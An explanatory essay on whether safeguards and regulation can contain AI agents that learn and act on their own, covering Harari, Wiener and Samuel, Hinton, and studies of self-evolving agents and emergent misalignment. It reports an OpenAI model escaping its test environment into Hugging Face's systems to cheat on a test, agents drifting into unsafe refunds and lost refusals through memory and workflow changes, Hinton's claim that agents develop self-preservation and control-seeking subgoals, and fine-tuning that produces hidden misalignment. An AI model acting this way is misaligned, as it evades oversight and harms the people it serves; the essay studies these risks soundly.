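# Can safety mechanisms and regulation contain an AI that learns and acts on its own?

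## What is an AI that learns and acts on its own, and what would it mean to contain it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, without a human choosing each one. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web and make purchases. These agents get their abilities mostly from training on examples, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. Developers have built safety mechanisms around agents and lawmakers have begun to regulate them, but some writers, most prominently the historian Yuval Noah Harari, argue that both groups misunderstand a machine that can learn and decide for itself. The dispute is hard to follow at first because "learning", "acting on its own" and "containing" each have more than one meaning.

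### How developers make an agent

An agent is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images, and returns text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the model works through examples during training, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Engineers don't pick the individual values, and the model ends up using patterns that this process found in the data.

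Training has two main stages. In the first, the model usually learns to predict what comes next in a passage, using billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. In the second stage, the developer trains the model by reward. The model attempts a task, people or an automatic check score the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the check may be whether the program passes its tests.

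A reward is a less specific instruction than a rule, because the developer specifies what earns a high score and leaves the method to trial and error. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what falls under the European Union's AI Act, make a related distinction between explicit objectives, which developers encode directly, and implicit objectives, which can only be inferred from the system's behavior. Implicit objectives may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings. The Act's recitals acknowledge that a system's objectives can differ from the purpose its provider intends. The Commission gives the mild example of an office assistant whose objective is to answer questions accurately and whose purpose is to help one department with its work.

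A model alone only produces output. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary software, called scaffolding, and connect it to tools such as a file system, a web browser or a store of notes that serves as memory. The user states a goal in plain language. The model writes a first step, perhaps a command to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command and feeds back the result, and the model writes the next step based on that result. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is done or something stops it. Some of the tools may be other agents, in which case a lead agent divides the job among subagents that each run their own loop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes an agent by four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution.

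Deployment means putting a trained model to use, either inside the company that built it or with the public. Developers keep updating the product after deployment.

### Learning is one thing and acting is another

A thermostat acts on its own, switching the heating on and off all winter, but it doesn't learn. A spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, picking up patterns that nobody spelled out, but all it does is sort incoming email. A coding agent may both learn and act on its own, since it gets its skills from training and can then spend hours choosing its own next steps.

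European law also separates the two properties. Under the AI Act's definition, a system must have some degree of autonomy to count as AI, but it need not be able to learn after deployment. Every trained model learned something before its release, but only some keep learning while in use, which engineers call continual learning. Any trained model may have learned something its developers did not expect and did not catch in testing. With continual learning, the system may also have changed since they tested it.

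Autonomy is also something that people choose. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision about how far an agent operates without its user's involvement, and separates it from agency, the capacity to act intentionally. A program that runs calculations unsupervised all day has a lot of autonomy but not much agency. An agent that has powerful tools but must seek approval at each step has more agency than autonomy. The same coding model can ask permission before every command or work through the night without asking, depending on a setting.

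This somewhat weakens the idea that machines escape supervision by themselves, since most agents that run unsupervised do so because a person chose not to supervise them. It doesn't address the worry about learning, because developers have no comparable setting for what a model picks up in training.

### What agents could do by late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the product page of one leading model, lists everyday tasks for it: filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software. The Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance jobs, covers harder work.

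Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 finished projects, including architectural designs, video games and data analyses. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200; the largest took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

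In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance jobs it was tested on. By the middle of 2026 Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that this later version scored 41.3% that November and gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 20.8%. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 could also run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

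A score of 41.3% does not mean that agents can do 41.3% of jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most employment, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with other people during the project. The score also measures only whether the finished work was good enough, so an agent could pass even if it read files it should not have read. For containment, the days of unattended work probably matter more than the percentage, because an agent that works for days takes many actions that no person has looked at.

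### Four kinds of constraint

A coding agent asked to tidy up a retailer's customer database might delete records it should have kept. The retailer, the developer and the government each have ways to prevent this, but their methods act on different things.

Built-in safeguards are part of the AI product and act on the model or on its inputs and outputs. The developer may have trained the model to refuse destructive commands, or added a filter that catches them. Fable 5.2 has safeguards of this sort for other dangers. When they flag a query about biology or cybersecurity, the product often sends it to a less capable model.

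An outside limit acts on the agent's surroundings. The retailer can have the agent work on a copy of the database on an isolated computer, or give it a password that allows reading but not deleting. Unlike a trained refusal, which depends on the quality of the training, such a limit holds whatever the model writes, provided that the software enforcing it has no hole. This idea, called least privilege, is the first of Casper and Mindermann's ten principles for managing agents. It means that an agent should have only the access its task requires.

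Human oversight applies to the people running the system and determines who must approve a deletion, who reads the log and who can halt the job. Casper and Mindermann rightly list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles, since stopping a system in time requires both a stop button and someone watching who can use it. Oversight is weak when people can't respond quickly enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents act by themselves, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage.

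Legal rules act on the company, not directly on a model's weights. A statute can require the developer to test the product, or make the retailer pay customers whose data it lost. Law therefore works largely through the other constraints, because a firm that faces a fine has a reason to install filters, withhold passwords and pay reviewers. It is often unclear which firm should face the fine, because the developer, the business that deploys the agent, the cloud platform and the open-source projects whose code it uses all share responsibility. Casper and Mindermann conclude that none of these can make agents trustworthy on its own.

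Engineers usually combine several protections, an approach they call defence in depth. A new layer adds more protection if it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. Users can still sometimes get harmful output from a model by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and a rewording that gets past a trained refusal may also get past a filter. A password that gives the model read-only access to data prevents it from changing that data with that password, however the request is worded.

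### Three meanings of "contain"

Guaranteed containment, the most demanding sense of the word, means certainty that the system will never cause a defined harm. An engineer can state precisely what it means for the retailer's agent never to delete a record, and might be able to prove that it cannot, but nobody can do the same for "never harm the business". Risk-limited containment is less demanding and means keeping the probability or size of the harm below a stated level. Correction in time means noticing a failure and stopping or repairing it before the harm becomes irreversible, even if failures are quite frequent.

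British banks have long operated without guaranteed containment of payment fraud, and they do not expect it. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, they stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take in 2025 through unauthorised fraud, meaning payments the account holder never approved. Criminals still took £703.4 million in 3.8 million cases. If containment had to be certain, the banks' efforts would count as a failure every year, no matter how much they improved.

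The record looks quite different when measured as a risk. Card fraud came to 0.057% of card spending in 2025, down from 0.084% in 2016. If a regulator had set a ceiling of 0.1%, the banks would have stayed under it in all ten years. They also correct in time, at least from the customer's side, because they refund almost all card fraud, although the thief usually keeps the money.

The banks manage this against opponents who adapt. Chips made cards hard to copy, and losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Criminals now talk customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that were meant to protect online payments. They also persuade people to send the money themselves. Banks count this type of fraud separately, and losses to it rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. The fact that a risk limit held last year is weak evidence that it will hold against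 a method of attack that appeared this year, so the banks have to keep measuring.

Fraud suits this treatment because there are millions of cases a year, enough to show whether a defence works, and because a bank can refund the money. These reasons may not apply to every AI failure. Both apply to an agent that orders too many office supplies, but neither applies to loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. There is no record of past cases from which to estimate a rate, and no equivalent of a refund. Developers already face a milder form of the second problem, because they cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download.

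## Why do some say that safeguards and rules misunderstand the problem?

Yuval Noah Harari, the author of *Sapiens*, bases his objection to safety mechanisms on the definition of AI. He thinks most people picture a machine that stays the way its makers left it, and then ask how to make it safe. In his view, a machine is AI only if it can change after its makers have finished it, which means it can also change after the safety work is done.

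### The coffee machine and the knife

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk he gave in Beijing, Harari (2025) uses a coffee machine to explain how AI differs from automation. An ordinary machine follows a fixed procedure to make an espresso when someone presses the button. Suppose instead that the machine has watched a customer for several weeks, predicts that she wants an espresso, and has it ready before she touches anything. Harari counts this machine as AI because it has learned something and made a decision. If the next day it offers her a drink it invented itself, it is clearly AI.

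Later in the talk he grants that people build these machines and can try to make them safe. But he has already defined AI as something that learns and changes by itself, so AIs can change radically and unpredictably "no matter how humans designed them originally".

At Davos in January 2026, Harari compared AI to a knife. In Digital Watch's transcript of the session, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he says that a person decides whether a knife cuts salad or kills someone, whereas AI is a knife that makes the choice itself. He also told a story from medieval Britain, part history and part myth, in which King Vortigern hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that their employers were rich, weak and divided, and took the country. Harari said leaders understand that a mercenary may rebel, but don't consider that AI might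 do the same when they bring it in to fight a war.

The argument behind these examples has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself.
2. Anything that changes by itself can depart from its original design.
3. So no original design can guarantee how an AI will later behave.

The conclusion follows, but it may tell us little about real machines because the first premise is a definition. In an October 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), Harari said that a machine able to decide and invent by itself is "by definition" one whose development we cannot predict. The unpredictability therefore follows from his choice of words. His definition is narrower than the one in European law, and it doesn't establish which products on sale meet it. A company could escape the argument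 entirely by freezing its model's weights, which is surely not what Harari has in mind.

One way to repair the argument is to count training as part of "learn and change." The premise then covers nearly every current model, but more rigorous testing before release might find dangers that arise in training, unlike those that arise after release.

The second premise is true but fairly weak. A spam filter that keeps learning can depart from its design only by sorting mail badly. Harari's favourite example of alien inventiveness is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that human players had never found. AlphaGo's moves were unpredictable but always legal, because ordinary code gave it only legal moves to choose from. Likewise, the coffee machine can invent only drinks that it can make from what is in its tanks. Harari could reply that Go has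 a complete list of legal moves, while war and finance don't. That seems right, and it means that the danger depends on what people connect the machine to as well as on how it learns.

### From "not guaranteed" to "not controllable"

Harari's conclusion implies that safeguards are futile only if people can't control anything they can't guarantee. Harari doesn't state this premise, and it is false. British banks can't guarantee that a given payment is honest, but they keep card fraud to a small fraction of spending. No upbringing guarantees how a person will behave as an adult, but employers, courts and neighbours still exert a good deal of control. The three-step argument rules out guaranteeing containment through design alone, but it leaves open containment that limits the risk and correction in time.

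Harari has a better argument for worrying about those, and it doesn't depend on the definition. He said in Beijing that people have thousands of years of experience with one another and know something about the human craving for power and what keeps it in check. They have almost no experience with AI, and even primitive systems have already lied, manipulated and adopted goals their developers did not foresee. He finds it odd that the heads of AI companies say they must race because they can't trust their human competitors, and then tell him they expect to trust the superintelligent machines they are building.

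This claim rests on missing evidence, so each year of testing and use should weaken it, unless new systems differ so much from old ones that the earlier evidence no longer applies. That might well be the norm when models as capable as those of late 2026 arrive every few months.

### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made a more careful version of the argument 65 years before the Beijing talk. His main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was a checkers program at IBM. A simple checkers program gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces lost or freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the games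 it won, and uses those weights from then on. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the IBM program could beat the person who wrote it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their maker.

With the word "completely," Wiener went beyond Harari's conclusion and added the problem of time. He allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but a fast machine can finish its task long before they do, and by then their criticism is useless. A switch also helps only if someone knows that the machine needs stopping. Wiener compared the operator to a patient whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't feel where his legs are. In a more ordinary example, an owner sets a bottle factory to maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

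Wiener's bottle factory does what its owner asked without changing itself, but it acts quickly and while he isn't looking. Wiener therefore gives a reason why people can fail to correct a machine in time, and he doesn't need a special definition of AI. Harari's premises don't supply such a reason.

He also saw a difficulty with training. A machine meant to run a nuclear war can't learn from real ones, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country actually wants, the machine may sacrifice national survival to win on points. Developers who train models by reward face the same problem on a smaller scale whenever a model can score highly without producing a good result. Wiener wrote that if nobody can step in once a machine has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

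Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program had learned to beat him, replied in the journal *Science* that September. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or ones the machine derives from them using the programmer's rules.

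Samuel explained his confidence to Fortune magazine four years later. Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel credited his program's wins to memory and speed, and said it used no technique that a person couldn't know. It did in seconds an analysis that would take a man years. Samuel meant this to be reassuring, but it comes close to conceding Wiener's point about time, because nobody could check such an analysis before the program's next move.

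His deeper reason was that people would have to understand intelligence to program it, and that their control would grow with their understanding. He admitted that networks of artificial neurons seemed to be an exception. Some researchers were building networks whose connections strengthened automatically after successful responses, and in theory such a machine might come to act independently of people. But Samuel thought that anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Others estimated that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion.

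Nobody has copied the brain, but today's models are networks of artificial neurons, and engineers train them without first understanding the skills that training produces. The exception Samuel dismissed is now the usual method, and building a capability no longer requires understanding it. That doesn't prove Wiener right about the danger. Samuel had a reasonable case for the first twenty years, and in 1981 he was still calling Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complaining that people blamed the computer for man's failings.

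### Can the less intelligent control the more intelligent?

A separate argument is that the more intelligent a machine is, the harder it is to control, whether or not it changes. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), an edited conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa, Harari says that neither history nor evolution offers a case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens don't control humans, and he expects the gap between people and AI to be at least as wide. Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, also thinks AI will be harder to control as it gets smarter. Wiener had earlier compared the problem to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible.

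If sound, this argument would be stronger than the argument from change, because it would apply even to a model with frozen weights. But the evidence for it is thin. Nature has no examples, good or bad, of a weaker party that designs a stronger one, chooses what it learns, runs its power supply and decides what it can reach. Nobody knows how that would go, so the record doesn't show that control is impossible.

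Harari also said in Beijing that humans run the planet, and chimpanzees and elephants don't, because humans can build trust with strangers and cooperate in very large numbers. He denied that greater intelligence was the reason. If he is right, a machine would need more than greater intelligence to rule, because it would also need a position from which to act.

*Bureaucracy is AI's habitat* (Neely, 2026) describes a talk Harari gave in Milan about the objection that an AI dropped in a jungle could do nothing. Harari answered that modern societies have built a habitat in which people can use documents to do what would otherwise take force. A banker who can't use an axe can clear a forest by moving paperwork through the financial system, and he said AI is very good at paperwork. Neely, a governance adviser in Sydney, thinks the talk is more elegant than well supported, but he takes from it the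 practical question of which decisions an AI system can already trigger without a human signature. For now, at least, people decide which ones those are, though a much more intelligent system might be good at persuading them to allow more.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, Fortune (2025) reported. He wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, though according to Entrepreneur, he said he didn't know how to do this technically.

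The example of a mother and baby doesn't show that containment can work, because a baby can't restrict its mother, inspect her plans or switch her off. It gets its way because she cares what happens to it. Hinton is really proposing to replace control with alignment, which means making the AI's goals match what people need. TechCentral.ie quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to be able to correct a mistake, since nobody could remove the AI if developers got its maternal instincts slightly wrong.

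### Agent or tool?

Some of Harari's critics reject his starting point, that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan (2025) replies to him directly in *AI is not an agent*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and she argues that current machines do none of this. She also thinks that calling machines agents has a political effect, because it takes agency away from ordinary people and appears to give it to machines, when it really goes to those who design and control them.

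Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, denies that AI systems form goals of their own. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he argues that a computer carries out the goals people give it, and that when it does something else, it has a bug. His example is a July 2026 incident involving a model whose safeguards OpenAI had disabled for a test. Told to look for advanced ways of attacking computer systems, the model got out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for material that would help it cheat on the test. Then it finished the assignment and reported its results. Kaplan says a machine with its own ambitions would have done something else with its freedom.

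He is probably right about the ambitions, but the model still escaped a test environment built to contain it, with no goal beyond a good result. Calling this a bug doesn't make containment any easier, because the program got through the defences of two companies.

Hinton's account of the danger doesn't rely on independent ambitions either. He says in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that the trouble comes from subgoals they derive along the way. In Las Vegas he said he expects any smart agent to develop two of these, staying alive and getting more control. The reasoning is that a system can't finish a job once someone switches it off, and that more control helps with almost any job. These subgoals are very nearly Samuel's "subsidiary intentions". Samuel found them reassuring because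 they came from the programmer's instructions, but Hinton thinks this origin is what makes them hard to avoid.

Harari's best example doesn't even require an AI to have a self, only to select content in ways its owners didn't foresee. In the 2024 interview he described how social media companies gave their ranking algorithms the goal of increasing user engagement. The algorithms learned to promote material that provoked hatred, fear and greed, because it kept people on the site. He said this helped to fuel the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar between 2016 and 2018, when Facebook had only a handful of people, none of whom spoke Burmese, overseeing millions of users there. He acknowledged that hatred of the Rohingya was much older than Facebook.

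So the argument about containment doesn't require agency in Margaryan's demanding sense, only a system that pursues a goal and sometimes picks actions nobody anticipated. Harari's working definition is about as modest. In *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), he told El País that an agent is an entity that makes decisions, and gave the example of an armed drone choosing which building to hit. He slips into the stronger sense when he describes the mercenaries, who wanted the land for themselves, and when he said at Davos that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. Without those additions, his argument is somewhat less dramatic and his case for expecting a rebellion is much weaker, unless Hinton's subgoals can produce one. The three steps about design are unaffected.

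Margaryan's point about responsibility also holds. Facebook's managers chose the engagement goal and decided how many Burmese speakers to hire, and Harari said in the same interview that he didn't want to absolve them. By August 2026 he was making a similar complaint to Margaryan's. In an interview with The Economist, summarised in InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), he said that the people who call the loss of human control inevitable are often the heads of AI companies, and that making this claim relieves them of responsibility.

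But deciding who is to blame for a system doesn't settle whether anyone can stop it. A court may hold a company liable for something its engineers tried and failed to halt. Calling the system a "tool" or an "agent" doesn't settle whether it can be stopped either. Harari defines a tool as something its user fully controls, so anyone who accepts that definition and calls AI a tool has already assumed that its users fully control it.

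### What Harari wants from regulators

Despite his line about design, Harari has asked for regulation for years. The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI* (2023) reports that, at a United Nations summit in 2023, he said AI should pass safety checks before release, as drugs and cars do. He wanted to slow deployment but let development continue, and he compared an advanced AI to a dangerous virus, which is tolerable in a laboratory as long as nobody lets it out.

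In the Beijing talk, he gave warnings but also said "Together, humans can control AI", provided that people first learn to trust one another. At Davos he pressed leaders to decide whether their laws would recognise AIs as legal persons, which suggests he thinks law matters. In London he said "we are still in control" and that he didn't want to stop AI, which can do a lot of good in medicine and transport. He opposes the race to superintelligence. He told The Economist that on present trends AI will quite likely outthink people within ten years and take control, but that governments can prevent this if they act now.

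Hinton also wants rules. In October he argued that developers should have to prove a frontier model is safe before releasing it, with independent evaluation, as drug companies do, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) on the Chinese site 虎嗅网. He thought there might be only a year or two left to set this up. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also joined 400 scientists that month in calling for a global body to contain AI.

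Harari's laboratory comparison is less convincing now that OpenAI's model has reached Hugging Face from inside a test environment. His own first premise, that AI learns and changes by itself, weakens his comparison with drugs. A pill has the same chemistry after approval as it had in the trial, so the trial results still apply to what patients swallow. If an AI changes by itself once it is in use, the results of a test before release may no longer apply a year later. Regulators could repeat the test or forbid changes without a new one. Which of these they need, if either, depends on how much the systems on sale change.

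## How much does an AI change after its safeguards are built in?

The weights of a commercial language model usually don't change while people use it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal practice, in which developers train a model once and freeze it, and improving it takes another training run. Harari's coffee machine, which picks up its customer's habits, learns more during use than the model inside a typical chatbot.

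Continual learning is sold in products narrower than large language models. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a new feature from MVTec, a maker of industrial vision software, that lets a model adapt when production conditions change. For large language models, continual learning seems to have remained mostly a research subject through late 2026. One reason may be testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is that it loses its certification, which matters more than the computing time. The benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals that accumulate between a model's release and retirement all apply to one set of weights, so once the weights change, the product is, strictly speaking, untested.

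Most language models in use do not literally change by themselves. But a model's output depends on the text it receives as well as its weights, and an agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools let it do.

### What can change around a frozen model

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into four parts: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the order of steps and the way several model calls combine. They write the whole agent as θ. After each task an update rule *f* produces the next version:

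θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*)

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and *r* is the feedback it got. The rule can change any of the four parts, so the other three can change while the model stays fixed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, calls an agent self-evolving when such updates happen while it runs, as part of its own loop.

The changes differ in who makes them, whether people can inspect them and whether people can undo them.

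| What changes | Who changes it | Can people inspect it? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the current session | The user, and whoever wrote the files and web pages the agent reads | Yes, if the system keeps a log | Yes, by starting a new session |
| Stored memory | The agent, or the software around it | Yes, though there may be thousands of entries | Yes, by deleting entries, if someone knows which ones |
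| Tools | The business that connects them, or an agent that writes or downloads them | Yes, where the code is available | Yes, by removing the tool |
| Instructions, workflow or scaffolding code | The business, or an agent with permission to edit them | Yes | Yes, if someone kept the old version |
| Weights, through fine-tuning | The customer | Mostly by testing | Yes, by returning to the earlier weights |
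| Weights, through an update | The developer | Mostly by testing | Yes, while the developer keeps the old model available |
| Weights, through an agent's own action | An agent with access to the weights | Mostly by testing, if anyone knows it happened | Yes, if a clean copy survives |

Undoing a change restores the agent but doesn't repair any damage the agent did in the meantime. For example, if a faulty tool has leaked a customer list, removing the tool doesn't make the list private again.

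### An assistant that learns to give refunds

Suppose a shop refunds unworn shoes within 30 days, and its AI assistant runs on a model with fixed weights. After each chat, the customer rates it from one to five stars, and the software saves a note of the request, what the assistant did and the rating. When a new request arrives, the software finds the most similar notes and adds them to the text the model reads.

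Suppose an AI customer service assistant is instructed to keep customers satisfied and saves a note of each decision and its rating. On Monday, a customer asks for a refund on boots she has worn all winter. The assistant correctly refuses and gets one star. On Tuesday, a more persuasive customer makes the same request, and the assistant gives in and gets five stars. When a third customer asks on Wednesday, the assistant reads both notes along with its instruction and grants the refund. That earns another five stars and another note, so by Thursday the evidence for granting refunds is stronger. A month later, the assistant is offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them.

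An engineer who compared the weights before and after would find no difference. The developer's safety tests would also give the same results, because the developer runs them without the shop's notes. The shop's managers see excellent ratings. The shop can read the notes, which are in plain language, but each one is true. A customer did ask for a refund, got one and was pleased. The mistake is in what the model infers from all the notes together.

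Once somebody notices, the shop can easily get the assistant to refuse again by deleting the notes, but the money is already gone. A limit outside the assistant would have worked better. If the payment software checks the purchase date itself and rejects anything older than 30 days, the assistant can't refund last winter's boots, whatever it has learned. The software can't tell whether someone has worn a pair bought last week, so for recent purchases the shop might cap the daily refund total or have an employee approve each refund.

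Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent whose underlying model did not change, and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs show that sometime after round 50 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on associated refunds with high ratings. Ten queries is a small test, but the result shows how one incident can change an agent that had seemed stable for fifty rounds.

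The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. Without the history, none of the models they tried acted unsafely. With it, leading models of 2025 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the action that had received good ratings, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and deep breathing to a person who had been shot. The researchers wrote the histories to provoke unsafe choices, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a real business. The comparison with zero is more useful, because it shows that testing a model without such a history can miss the problem completely.

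### Getting better at the job and worse at refusing

The refund assistant learned something false about what its employer wanted, but an agent can also lose safe behaviour while learning things that are true and useful. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and save the strategies that helped. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this work to 54.4% when the saved strategies were included in the text it was given. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

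Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original rate. Deleting the strategies should restore that rate, because the underlying model is the same, but the agent would lose what it had learned about repairing software. A business that has paid for that learning may not want to give it up.

A safety rule can also be lost if it is stored only in the agent's memory, so a rule that must last should be kept where the agent can't edit it. Many systems keep the memories that help with tasks and merge or drop the rest. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that safety-relevant memories can fade as performance-related ones pile up, leaving later versions of the agent with no record of the rule.

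Changes to tools and workflows are easier to read than changes to weights, but reading them may not reveal the danger. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, an automatic method spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for coding tasks, and the agent's refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow produced three answers independently, then combined them into one. A reviewer could have read every line of it without seeing anything wrong, but the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most harmful.

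The trouble with tools often came from reusing them. The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and might lead the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second called for a similar tool in a riskier setting, such as an archive built to reach files outside its folder. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. They were worse at judging other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the best model refused to adopt only 7.28% of them. Adding one sentence that told it to check for safety first raised this to 69%, but it still adopted almost a third.

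Safety declined more slowly under self-training, in which a model generates its own practice tasks and updates its weights on the results. Shao and colleagues followed two models through 200 steps and found a gradual decline, even though the practice material contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Monthly tests would probably catch a decline this gradual, but they would be much less useful for the refund agent, which changed within ten conversations.

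### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, using far fewer examples than the original training. A customer can do it through a developer's service or on weights downloaded from the internet. Unlike a memory, the resulting changes are in the weights, where nobody can simply read them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as ten adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety, and that ordinary, well-meant training data can also weaken it.

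In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without being asked to and without telling the user. The model went on to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about topics unrelated to programming. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the model behave badly in general, an effect Betley's team called emergent misalignment.

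Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original team found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions it had selected afterwards, but only 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, so that any difference between the two had to come from the insecurity and not from fine-tuning itself. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, one of which began with a friend's betrayal. The version trained on secure code had the betrayed person end the friendship, while the other had them take a gun and go looking for the friend.

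GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned the coding task first and became misaligned later. In five of seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. They conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable side effect of training for too long.

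That helps anyone who saves intermediate versions and tests them. But both of the consistently affected models were very large, with more than 200 billion weights, and the models people trust with serious work tend to be large too. The choice of fine-tuning examples also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment in all four of its models, at rates of roughly 17% to 35%, after fine-tuning on three other datasets. Misalignment can also appear without any change to the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which harmful medical or security examples in the prompt were enough to produce it, at rates between 2% and 17%.

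Other follow-up studies make the phenomenon look less mysterious and less stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that superficial features of the training data, such as answer length, strongly affected how quickly a model seemed to recover. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If that method improves, some of these changes will become predictable, which would weaken Harari's argument in a way that freezing the weights does not.

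The most worrying follow-up for safeguards is *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which tested the obvious remedies, including mixing good examples in with the bad ones and adding good examples afterwards. Both appeared to work. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code, 22.3% were misaligned. Even training on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones didn't fully remove the problem.

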